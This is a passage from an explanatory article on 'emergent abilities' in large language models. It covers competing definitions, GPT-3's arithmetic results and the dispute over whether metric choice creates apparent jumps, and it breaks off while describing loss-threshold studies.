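# Emergent capabilities in large language models, and the objection that the term hides human design choices

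## What researchers mean by an emergent ability

Researchers who study large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, commonly use "emergent ability" to mean two different things. It is either an ability that appears in large models but not in small ones, or an ability that a model has although nobody set out to train it. The difference matters in practice because developers have little time to prepare for a dangerous skill that appears without warning.

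A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To generate text, a program picks a likely token, appends it and runs the model again. The parameters start out random. During training, an algorithm called backpropagation repeatedly adjusts them to make the tokens that came next in the training text more probable. Nobody types in facts or rules of grammar. Programmers specify how the network learns from data, but not how it will produce a given result, as CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains. Researchers have not agreed on when a model counts as "large". Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, a critique of five common claims about these models, define the word by the amount of training data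 and suggest a threshold of one billion tokens, which they admit is arbitrary.

Training usually has two phases. In pretraining, the model's only task is prediction on an enormous body of text. The text itself contains the right answers, so developers can use far more of it than anyone could label by hand. Post-training then adjusts the model with more deliberately chosen material, such as instructions paired with good responses, people's ratings of the model's outputs, or rewards for solving problems. Few-shot prompting involves no training. A user puts a few worked examples into the input, and the model continues the pattern while its parameters stay the same.

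Researchers measure how badly a model predicts text with a quantity called the loss. For a text of N tokens,

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. At one in a hundred, the loss would be about 4.6.

Loss falls as scale grows, and scale can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that training takes. These usually rise together, though not always. Chinchilla, a model from the company DeepMind, has a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor Gopher and took about the same compute to train. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to smaller models, that says how the loss will fall. A common form is

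L(C) = E + A/C^α

where C is training compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and A and α come from the fit. Such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude, according to Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*.

However, a scaling law predicts a model's average loss over all the text, and most of what people want to know about a model is more specific. Three-digit addition makes up very little of the text on the web, so the average loss can fall smoothly while a model's score on addition stays flat for a long time and then climbs. Models tend to get better at many tasks as their loss falls, but the law does not predict which tasks will improve, or when.

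### From physics to language models

Language model researchers cite Anderson's essay *More Is Different* (1972) for the idea of emergence, although it never uses the word, as *Philip Warren Anderson* (2025), an account of the physicist's work, points out. Anderson was arguing with other physicists about which sciences count as fundamental. He accepted reductionism, the view that everything obeys the same basic laws, but denied that it implies what he called constructionism, the ability to start from those laws and work out the rest. He argued that with large numbers of particles, new properties appear at each level of complexity, and that understanding them requires its own research.

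The essay's main example is a series of molecules of increasing size. Ammonia is a small pyramid that turns itself inside out some 30 billion times a second by quantum tunnelling, so it never keeps one orientation for long. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and flips a tenth as often. A sugar molecule made by a living organism has about 40 atoms, spirals one way and never flips. The same laws govern all three, but lasting handedness appears only in larger molecules. Anderson's claim about prediction was only that deriving such behaviour from the basic laws is extremely hard. Physicists, for example, had every law they needed to explain superconductivity for 30 years before anyone explained it.

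Later writers gave the term more meaning. In *Emergence*, a survey ranging from physics to sociology, McKenzie (2025) treats novelty as the only defining feature of emergence. The whole must have a property that its parts lack, such as the shininess of a piece of gold, which a single gold atom doesn't have. Unpredictability and sudden change, the two features that most discussion of language models focuses on, often accompany emergence, but McKenzie finds that nobody has established either as necessary or sufficient for it.

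The word "emergent" reached a wide audience in AI through Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a report from Stanford University. They call a system's behaviour emergent when training induces it implicitly and nobody constructs it explicitly. They describe the history of AI as one of increasing emergence. Machine learning systems learned how to perform a task from examples instead of following a programmer's rules, and deep learning systems also learned which features of the data to rely on. The next step was GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for its predecessor GPT-2. Users could adapt GPT-3 to a new task by describing it or giving examples in the prompt. Bommasani and colleagues call this "an emergent property that was neither specifically trained for nor anticipated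 to arise".

That phrase contains two claims, one about what the developers did and one about what they expected, and either can be true without the other. The report also makes clear that implicit behavior still depends on human choices. It follows a model from data creation through curation, training and adaptation to deployment, and notes that even the most permissive crawl of the internet requires selection and filtering.

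A year later, Wei and colleagues gave the term its most cited definition, which counts an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They adapted it from a blog post by the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who had taken inspiration from Anderson, and they surveyed dozens of tasks that seemed to fit, including three-digit addition. Anderson was describing how the state of matter differs when there are more particles of the same kind, while Wei and colleagues were describing how test scores differ when models have more compute and parameters, usually with more text.

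The formal definition is also looser than the discussion around it. Wei and colleagues describe performance that stays near random up to a critical threshold and then rises well above it, and they compare this to a phase transition, such as water freezing. But as CSET notes, the definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability. Taken literally, it would cover a professional basketball player's skills, which the player lacked at age five and acquired through steady practice.

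The threshold for an ability can also change, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, and they expect that better data could lower it. In one of their examples, post-training on tasks phrased as instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer perform worse, and helped only at around 100 billion. Shortly afterwards, another group induced the same instruction-following in smaller models of a different design.

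### Four senses of one word

Rogers and Luccioni sort the ways in which researchers use "emergent" of a property into four:

- The model shows the property although nobody explicitly trained it for that. This is the untrained sense, and Bommasani and colleagues are the example.
- The model learned the property from its pretraining data.
- Smaller models lack the property and larger ones have it. This is the scale sense of Wei and colleagues.
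- As in the scale sense, but the property also arrives sharply, at a size that nobody could foresee.

Translation can be emergent in some of these senses and not in others. Imagine that a company pretrains three models, with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, on the same web pages and gives them no translation exercises. The smallest cannot translate English sentences into usable French, the middle one can translate about a third of them, and the largest can translate most. Translation is emergent in the untrained sense, because nobody trained the models for it. But if the web pages included bilingual dictionaries and manuals, the models also learned translation from data, which many readers would take to be the opposite of emergent. Translation is emergent in the scale sense, because the largest model can do it and the smallest cannot. It does not arrive sharply, because the middle model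 can already translate some sentences, but it would seem to if the company had trained only the smallest and largest models.

Rogers and Luccioni object to each usage. A property learned from pretraining data is the expected result of successful training, and could simply be called "learned". The scale sense is weakened when researchers produce the same behaviour in a small model. It is also weakened when the training text resembles the test, because a larger model can absorb more of that text and its advantage may then come from learning. They accept the argument that a sharp jump may come from the way researchers score the answers, and add that there is little evidence of sharpness in the first place. Developers commonly release models at only a few sizes, such as 13, 70 and over 150 billion parameters, and so few data points cannot show whether a rise is sudden.

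Jason Wei, first author of the 2022 paper, responded to such criticism in 2023 by arguing that tasks still differ greatly in how predictable they are. Results on some tasks can be predicted from a model a thousand times smaller, while results on others can't be predicted even from a model half the size. Rogers and Luccioni reply that these cases aren't comparable. The thousandfold prediction comes from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, whose developers had chosen the test in advance and worked to make the scaling predictable, whereas the failures come from tests that nobody had planned for.

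They give the untrained sense the most attention and split it into two readings. On the first, a property is emergent if the training data contained nothing relevant to it. On the second, it is emergent if the developers did not know that the data contained something relevant. If the company in the translation example had never checked its web pages for French, it could truthfully report an emergent ability on the second reading but not on the first.

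Rogers and Luccioni object to defining emergence by what developers don't know, because that would make training a language model "a very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web". They give the example of ChatGPT producing chess moves that looked plausible but were often illegal, which is about what one would expect of a model trained on web data with many chess transcripts.

Emergence without relevant data would be far more remarkable, and in 2024 they knew of no evidence for it. To establish a case, a researcher would have to show that nothing in the training text could have been the basis for the model's output. This is impossible when a company keeps its training data secret. Even with open data, nobody has a method for tracing an output to the many kinds of text that might have contributed to it. Writing new test questions does not solve the problem, because a new question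 may closely resemble an old one. In three popular question-answering benchmarks, about 30 per cent of the test items had near-duplicates in the training portion of the same dataset.

The argument is sound as a demand for proof, but it depends heavily on what counts as "relevant". If any text that helps is relevant, then it is true by definition that no ability of a system that learns from text is emergent. If only close matches are relevant, abilities that combine scattered material in a new way might qualify as emergent, and whether they exist is an open empirical question. Rogers and Luccioni do not say how close a match must be.

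### A stricter standard

All of these usages concern a model's outward behaviour or its makers' intentions. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think they miss the term's purpose. In complexity science, their field, emergence means that a system has reorganised so that a new, simpler description of it becomes possible. This need not happen abruptly. Their standard example is water. One could describe it by the position and momentum of every molecule, but fluid dynamics predicts its flow from a few bulk quantities. Physicists call such a description coarse-grained.

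For a language model, the equivalent would be a small set of internal variables that explain and predict its behaviour without reference to its billions of parameters. A jump in test scores does not show that such variables exist. Krakauer and colleagues point out that a computer program may go from not working at all to working perfectly when a programmer adds the last control loop, and nobody would call that emergence.

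They also distinguish two routes by which complex behaviour arises. In the "knowledge-out" systems of physics and chemistry, simple components following simple rules generate it. Quartz, for example, produces a voltage under pressure, although neither design nor selection gave it that property. Brains, economies and language models are "knowledge-in" systems, which draw their structure from a rich environment. Training exposes a language model to a vast amount of human writing and adjusts each of its parameters individually. The more information about the world this writing already contains, the less surprising it is when a model reproduces some of it, and the weaker the case for emergence.

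The standard is demanding, but a model could meet it. One candidate is OthelloGPT, a small network that researchers trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. They found that it had formed an internal representation of the state of the board, which nobody had built in. The result did not involve an increase in scale, so it does not fit Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence. Krakauer and colleagues regard it as promising but unproven, because a later study found that the supposed board model amounted to a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and the evidence that the network relied on it to choose moves was weak.

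Even a success of this kind would show only an emergent capability. Krakauer and colleagues reserve the term "emergent intelligence" for using such compact descriptions across a broad range of problems, usually by analogy, as when physicists extended the inverse square law from gravity to electrostatics and acoustics. A pocket calculator has many capabilities but no intelligence in this sense, because it cannot turn one of its functions into another. They expect language models to exceed people at many tasks, as calculators long have, but in 2025 they saw no proof of anything beyond that. Their conclusion depends partly on their definition of intelligence, which requires economy of means, so a system that solved very hard problems by brute force would not count as intelligent however many it solved.

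Others use a less strict definition. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that deep neural networks are emergent systems in the same sense as those of physics, chemistry and biology, because the behaviour of the whole comes from many simple units acting together and nobody can derive it from the units one by one. As evidence, Havlík cites the finding that changing a single parameter by one part in ten billion at the start of training can alter the outcome as much as starting again with new random numbers.

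This shows that the details of a network are hard to predict from the level below, but it does not provide the simpler, higher-level description that Krakauer and colleagues ask for. If this unpredictability is enough for emergence, the term applies throughout the field and cannot distinguish more surprising abilities from less surprising ones. Rogers and Luccioni grant that the philosophers' notion fits language models, but add that it fits equally well a simple network that classifies reviews as favourable or unfavourable. CSET likewise holds that every ability of a neural network is emergent in this broad sense.

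### How the literature uses the term

Most authors do not choose among these meanings. de Wynter (2024), in *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today’s LLM Research*, reviewed over 2,000 papers from 2020 to 2024, drawn from the most cited works that refer to the GPT-3 or GPT-4 papers. Claims of emergent behaviour were common. Among papers claiming state-of-the-art results, the share that also claimed emergence fell between 2023 and the first half of 2024. Only about a quarter of the papers that made both claims backed them with statistical tests or a breakdown of errors. This weakness is not specific to emergence, since only a quarter of all papers claiming state-of-the-art results included statistical tests. Claiming emergence made no detectable difference to how often a paper was cited.

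These figures are rough. A language model, GPT-4o, labelled the papers, and when de Wynter checked 100 of them by hand, its labels for emergence were right in 83, compared with an average of 92 per cent across all the criteria. GPT-4o was told to look for "claims of emergence" but was given no definition of the term, so the count combines papers in which it meant quite different things. De Wynter recommends that authors who evaluate emergence define it formally first.

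Some critics object to the word on other grounds. They argue that saying an ability "emerged" describes a product while leaving out the people who chose its data, rewards, tests and terms of release. In their view, the term can do harm even when it is accurate, because it is harder to hold anyone accountable for something that seems to have happened by itself.

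## Addition in GPT-3: the reported jump and its reanalysis

Arithmetic was one of the first abilities that researchers described as emerging with scale. The original results come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. OpenAI trained the model in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. For each kind of problem, the researchers generated 2,000 random questions, such as "What is 98 plus 45?", and placed a few solved examples before each one. They gave credit only for exactly the right answer.

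The largest model solved all the two-digit additions, 80 per cent of those with three digits, about 25 per cent of those with four and 9 or 10 per cent of those with five. The second largest, with 13 billion parameters, solved about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions and less than 10 per cent of every other kind of problem.

A larger model might do better because it has memorised more sums, so Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their three-digit problems. They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The search covered only two ways of writing a problem, but the model also often failed to carry a one, which suggested that it was attempting a calculation rather than recalling an answer. There is therefore little doubt that the largest model could do something the smaller ones could not. The dispute is about how suddenly the ability appeared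 and whether anyone could have predicted it.

### The reported threshold

Wei and colleagues took their main arithmetic example from BIG-Bench, a set of 204 tasks that 450 researchers compiled to test language models, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*. Its arithmetic task mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3's score stays close to zero until the model reaches 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² FLOPs of training compute. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the score doesn't rise until 68 billion parameters and 10²³ FLOPs, about five times as much of each.

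Wei and colleagues listed the scale at which each of some two dozen abilities first appeared. These are a few of their entries:

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, helped by written-out steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
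| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Identifying the meaning of a word in context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

In the eight-digit addition experiment, researchers trained LaMDA models to write out the intermediate steps of a calculation. This improved the scores of a model over 300 times smaller than the GPT-3 model that marks the threshold for three-digit addition. The comparison is loose because the smaller model's score may have improved without becoming good. Still, the size at which a model begins to add depends heavily on what people have trained it to do.

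Accounts of the GPT-3 result also disagree about where the jump is. *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, a Google research blog post by Wei and Tay (2022), describes a flat curve from 100 million to 13 billion parameters, followed by a jump. In the list of thresholds, however, the 13-billion-parameter model is the first that can add. The accounts differ partly because BIG-Bench and OpenAI set different problems. They also differ because a random guess at a three-digit sum is almost never right, so a score of a few per cent can count as "near zero" or as "well above chance". OpenAI trained no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so nobody knows the curve's shape between those sizes.

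Sorting tasks into emergent and non-emergent involved similar judgements. Two of the paper's authors went through 210 BIG-Bench tasks together and decided for each whether performance had stayed near random and then risen. They set no numerical cut-off for "near random" because they thought any cut-off would also be subjective. They found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent. A relatively low share of arithmetic and mathematics tasks were classed as emergent, although the famous example is an arithmetic task.

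Results from BIG-Bench also supported Wei and colleagues' caveat that thresholds can change. On 14 of its tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, even though PaLM had also used less training compute. Wei and colleagues suggested that the reasons might include better training data, with more code and more languages, and design differences such as splitting numbers into single digits. Nobody had tested these explanations one at a time, because training so many large models would cost too much.

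They also warned that exact-match scoring could make a series of small improvements look like a sudden one. To check this, they measured the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's performance had seemed to jump. The loss fell even among models whose scores were no better than chance, so the small models were improving before their scores rose. But on the three tasks that required the model to write an answer, the loss curve also had an "elbow" where the scores took off, so the underlying improvement seems to have sped up there too.

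### How steady improvement can produce a jump

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the warning about exact match into a mathematical argument. They begin by assuming that the loss on each token falls smoothly as models grow:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α

Here N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant, and α is negative, so the loss shrinks as N increases. This is a scaling law like the one in the previous section, with parameters in place of compute and no floor. Since the loss is minus the logarithm of p, the probability of the correct token,

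p = exp(−loss(N)) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

which climbs smoothly towards 1.

Now suppose that an answer has k tokens and that a researcher gives credit only if all of them are right. If the model's errors are independent of one another, the chance of a completely correct answer is the product of k equal probabilities:

accuracy ≈ p^k

A researcher could instead use the token edit distance, the number of tokens that one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Leaving aside answers of the wrong length, this is the expected number of wrong tokens:

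edit distance ≈ k(1 − p)

For an answer of five tokens, the two formulas give the following results.

| Probability of getting one token right | Loss per token | Accuracy | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.002 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

When p rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the average answer contains one fewer error and accuracy rises by about 3 percentage points. When p rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the average answer again contains one fewer error, but accuracy rises by 42 points. On a graph of accuracy, the second improvement looks like a breakthrough and the first is almost invisible, even though the model improved by the same amount each time.

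A small test makes the early part of the curve look even flatter. At p = 0.3, a model gets about one answer in 400 completely right. On a test of 100 questions, it would average 0.24 correct answers and score zero about four times out of five. A researcher who saw that score could easily conclude that the model cannot do the task at all. On a test of 10,000 questions, the same model would get about 24 right. Schaeffer and colleagues call this a lack of resolution, and add that having too few large models has a similar effect at the other end of the curve.

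The argument also accounts for the order in which abilities appear. Combining the formulas gives

accuracy ≈ exp(−k(N/c)^α)

so lengthening the answer has the same effect on accuracy as multiplying the loss. If α were −0.5, for example, a five-token answer would need 25 times as many parameters as a one-token answer to reach the same accuracy. Longer sums would then seem to emerge at larger sizes, as they do in Wei and colleagues' list, even though nothing special happens to the model at either size.

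Schaeffer and colleagues admit that errors are not independent, and they call one step of a related derivation "an approximation that would make most mathematicians cry". They defend the model on the grounds that its curves have the same shape as the published ones.

The simple formula does not fully account for OpenAI's own scores. The largest GPT-3 model scored 80 per cent on three-digit addition, which implies a 93 per cent chance of getting each digit right if the digits are independent. At that rate, it would score about 75 per cent on four-digit addition, but it scored about 25 per cent. Digits are only a rough substitute for tokens, since one token can cover several digits. Even so, the model seems to be less accurate on each digit in longer sums, and all-or-nothing scoring explains only part of the drop.

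### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first asked four models in the GPT-3 family to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. Accuracy appeared to jump with model size on answers of four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, performance improved gradually with size. They then generated more questions and found that even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance. As the formula predicts, accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer.

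The test's strength is that it keeps the outputs fixed, so any difference between the two curves must come from the scoring. Its weakness is that it covers only four models, because OpenAI's public interface offered only four sizes at the time (350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters). The reported threshold of 13 billion lies between the last two, which differ by a factor of 26. Four points can show that the smaller models were already improving, but not that the improvement was smooth across the range where the jump was supposed to occur. Beating chance is also weak evidence of ability on open-ended sums, because chance is close to zero and a model that gets one answer in a thousand right can beat it while still being useless for arithmetic.

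For the second test, Schaeffer and colleagues used the published BIG-Bench results. They reasoned that if emergence were a property of models, it should appear under any sensible metric. They used an existing "emergence score", which divides the difference between a model family's highest and lowest results by the typical change in results between neighbouring model sizes. Five models that scored 0, 1, 2, 3 and 60 per cent would have an emergence score of 60, while a steady climb of 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 per cent would give a score of 4. Of the 39 metrics that BIG-Bench's creators preferred for their tasks, at most 5 showed any sign of emergence.

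Since a high score only hints at emergence, they also examined the cases that Wei had identified by hand in *137 emergent abilities of large language models* (2022), which listed 67 tasks from BIG-Bench. The BIG-Bench cases involved only 4 of the 39 metrics, and over 92 per cent of them used either exact string match or multiple-choice grade, which gives a model full credit if it assigns the highest probability to the correct option and none otherwise.

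These figures fit the explanation but don't establish it. If most BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics, most emergent tasks would too, whatever the cause. Scoring the same task in two ways is a better test, and Schaeffer and colleagues did this with LaMDA, whose outputs were public. When they used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which LaMDA had seemed to jump under multiple-choice grade, the jumps disappeared. The Brier score measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. For a question with two options, it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct option. As that probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.49 and 0.51, the Brier score improves steadily, from 0.64 to 0.36, 0.26 and 0.24, while multiple-choice grade stays at zero for the first three and then rises to one.

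Schaeffer and colleagues also suggested that some jumps may have been accidents. They counted at least 220 tasks in BIG-Bench, about 40 metrics and 10 model families, and put the number of combinations at about a million, although these figures multiply to 88,000. Either way, someone who searches that many curves for a sudden rise will probably find a few by chance.

In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in networks that process images. Researchers had not reported emergent abilities in such networks, and Schaeffer and colleagues suspected the reason was that the field used less strict metrics. They trained networks of increasing size to compress and reconstruct small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly. Then they defined a new metric, the share of images whose error was below a chosen cut-off, and the ability to reconstruct images seemed to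 appear suddenly as the networks grew. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly.

This shows that a metric can make an ability look emergent when nothing abrupt has happened. It does not show how many of the published jumps in language models arose that way, and Schaeffer and colleagues became more cautious about this. In their preprint of May 2023, they wrote that the choice of metric was "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the version they presented at the NeurIPS conference that December, they called it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and allowed that others might be real. In both versions, they state that they are not ruling out emergent abilities in language models.

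### Objections to the reanalysis

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei (2023) accepts that some jumps disappear under other metrics but argues that this does not make them unimportant. Someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but neither is useful, and Wei thinks any rule for partial credit would be arbitrary.

Edit distance can give a better score to an answer that is further from the correct number. If the correct answer is 400, 399 is off by only one but has every digit wrong. 900 is off by 500 but scores better because two of its three digits are right. Quanta Magazine justified partial credit by pointing out that 376 is a much more accurate answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34, but this argument relies on numerical closeness, which edit distance does not measure.

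Partial credit can help track a model's progress even if its users have no interest in nearly correct answers. Wei agrees that a smooth metric would be very valuable if researchers could use it to predict when exact-match accuracy will rise, but in 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence that they could. His own group had found that the loss was falling before the scores rose, but still could not predict when they would rise. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly told Quanta Magazine that Schaeffer and colleagues do not explain how to tell in advance which metrics will improve abruptly, or when, so the abilities remain unpredictable.

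Many real tasks, not only tests, are all-or-nothing. The Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. A long chain of reasoning is like a series of hurdles, since one wrong step can ruin everything that follows. The post uses the same mathematics as Schaeffer and colleagues, but concludes that if a task requires every step to be right, p^k describes how useful the model is and the sharp rise is real.

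The post adds that researchers often don't know how to divide a complex task into simpler steps until they have solved it. They can divide addition in advance because the answer is a known string of digits. For a task such as finding a flaw in a large computer program, nobody can say beforehand how many steps there are or how likely a model is to get each one right.

Critics also question whether the jumps really disappear. Wei points out that smoothness on some tasks does not imply smoothness on all of them. The loss falls fairly evenly on the arithmetic task but has a large kink on a task that involves transliterating words from the phonetic alphabet. All-or-nothing scoring cannot be the cause, because the loss is continuous and gives credit for near misses. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that jumps also occur in other studies that use continuous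 metrics or require only a single prediction.

Wei and colleagues had already tried partial-credit metrics in 2022. They scored three tasks with several measures of overlap between a model's text and a reference answer, including BLEU and ROUGE, and the jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues respond that these metrics are sharp too. BLEU counts matching sequences of one, two, three and four words and multiplies the results together, so an answer with no matching four-word sequence scores zero even if most of its words are right. In simulations, both metrics fell steeply when the error rate per token rose only slightly. This is a good answer for BLEU and ROUGE, but it does not address the kinks in the loss.

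Jumps on multiple-choice tasks are harder for the reanalysis to explain. The model only has to choose an option, not get a whole string of tokens right, so p^k does not apply. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute these jumps to the all-or-nothing grade on each question. But a benchmark score is an average over many questions. If the questions vary in difficulty, models will start to get them right at different sizes, and the average will rise gradually even though each question flips from wrong to right. For the whole benchmark to jump, many questions have to flip at about the same size, and all-or-nothing grading does not explain why they would.

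Wei also mentions tasks on which scores first fall and then rise steeply as models grow. The simple formula cannot produce this pattern, because a steadily falling loss would make accuracy rise throughout.

Wei convincingly answers two of the weaker objections to the original claim. One was that the jumps come from plotting scale on a logarithmic axis, where each step multiplies the size of the model. Wei redrew the arithmetic graph on a linear axis, and the rise between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there. The other was that the curve would be smooth if researchers trained enough models of intermediate size. Wei accepts that this may be true, but replies that people still couldn't have predicted the rise from the flat part of the curve.

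The probability of the correct answer can improve smoothly with model size while the kind of answer a model favours changes. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues observed both in GPT-3 before the dispute began, in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020). They gave models of different sizes the question "What is 6 times 4?" and recorded the probability of each possible answer. The smallest models favoured small numbers close to 6 and 4, somewhat larger ones put more weight on multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest gave 24 a high probability. The loss on the correct answer improved smoothly across these sizes. When the researchers asked for the first and second presidents of the United States, tiny models gave little weight to any president, larger ones favoured George Washington for both, and only the largest got both right.

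Both "a steady fall in loss" and "a series of stages" describe these results accurately. The smooth loss curve doesn't show that a model has begun to prefer multiples of 4 and 6. Researchers could see that preference only by looking at the wrong answers, because neither the loss on the correct answer nor exact match measures which wrong answers a model gives.

Later studies have not settled the question. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes under several continuous measures, but these occur during the training of a single model, not between models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes an analysis of thousands of models that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities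 as contested.

### Would general AI be foreseeable?

Schaeffer drew a much broader lesson in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. Schaeffer suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying that AI systems will become unpredictable as they grow. The article concluded that nobody need fear stumbling onto artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. AGI might have huge consequences, Schaeffer said, but "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming".

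The paper supports a modest version of this claim. Developers will notice some abilities developing earlier if they test models at many sizes, with enough questions and with metrics that give partial credit, than if they rely on exact match and a hundred questions. An unwelcome surprise is therefore partly the result of how people chose to test.

The paper does not provide enough evidence for the stronger claim. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that certain curves look smooth on tasks with known answers, using metrics they chose after seeing the jumps. A forecaster has to choose the task and the metric beforehand. AGI has no answer key for calculating an edit distance, and people who worry about it are often concerned about skills that nobody has thought to test.

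The paper's formula also implies that forecasts of performance on long tasks will be unreliable. If a task has 100 steps and all of them must succeed, a model with a success rate of 97 per cent per step would complete the task about 5 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it would complete the task 37 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent, about 90 per cent of the time. A forecaster could predict the success rate per step to within three percentage points and still not know whether the next model will nearly always fail or nearly always succeed.

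The analysis also compares models that differ mainly in size. Within one family, developers keep the design and the training method much the same, so it is reasonable to extend a curve from small models to large ones. If they change the data or the training method, the constants in the formula may change, and the old curve may no longer apply. For example, some LaMDA models learned to write out their steps, and a forecast based on how models added without those steps would have missed the improvement.

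The most direct evidence against the stronger claim comes from Schaeffer's own later work. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues examined five model families on a dozen multiple-choice benchmarks. They measured how closely a model's result on each question correlated with its training compute at each stage of the calculation that turns raw probabilities into a score.

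They started with the probability that the model gives to the correct option out of everything it could have written. On a benchmark of science questions, this probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of the questions. They then considered only the listed options and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one, which reduced the share of questions above 0.75 to 40 per cent. Converting the result to accuracy weakened the correlation further.

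The loss of predictability comes from the wrong options. On a question with two options, a small model might give the correct one a probability of 2 per cent and the wrong one 1 per cent, with the rest spread over other text. A larger model might give them 4 and 5 per cent. The probability of the correct answer has doubled, as a scaling law might predict, but the model now chooses the wrong option. To forecast its choice, a researcher would also have to predict how the probability of each wrong option changes. Wei and colleagues had seen something similar in 2022. On their three multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together as models grew, then separated at the size where accuracy rose.

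Switching to a partial-credit metric does not solve this problem. The Brier score, which made LaMDA's jumps disappear in 2023, was hardly easier to predict from compute than the rescaled probabilities, because it also depends on the probabilities given to the wrong options. A curve can therefore be smooth on average while results on individual questions remain hard to forecast. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues think researchers may make progress by fitting scaling laws to the wrong answers as well as the right ones.

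## Loss thresholds, random seeds and forecasts: tests made after the metric objection

People arguing over GPT-3's arithmetic mixed up three questions: whether an ability appears sharply, whether anyone can predict when it will appear, and whether a better measure would show early signs of it while the usual score is still flat. The answers can differ. For example, water freezes sharply, but anyone with a thermometer can predict when, whereas exchange rates mostly drift in small steps that hardly anyone can predict.

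Since 2024, researchers have tested these questions on models they trained themselves and on public models with many released checkpoints (copies saved partway through training). Some abilities appear sharply in individual models, even under measures that give partial credit. Forecasts have also improved a great deal. In 2026 one group predicted a model's score to within three percentage points from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute, but the group's method needs tasks that someone has already solved.

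### A threshold in the loss

A model's size is a poor guide to its abilities. LLaMA-13B, for example, outscored GPT-3 on a standard exam benchmark with less than a tenth of the parameters, because its developers trained it on more text and filtered that text better. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) therefore plotted test scores against pretraining loss rather than model size.

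They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on up to 3 trillion tokens each and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models on between 33 and 500 billion tokens. All 31 models had the same basic design and learned from the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The tests used 12 benchmarks, six in each language.

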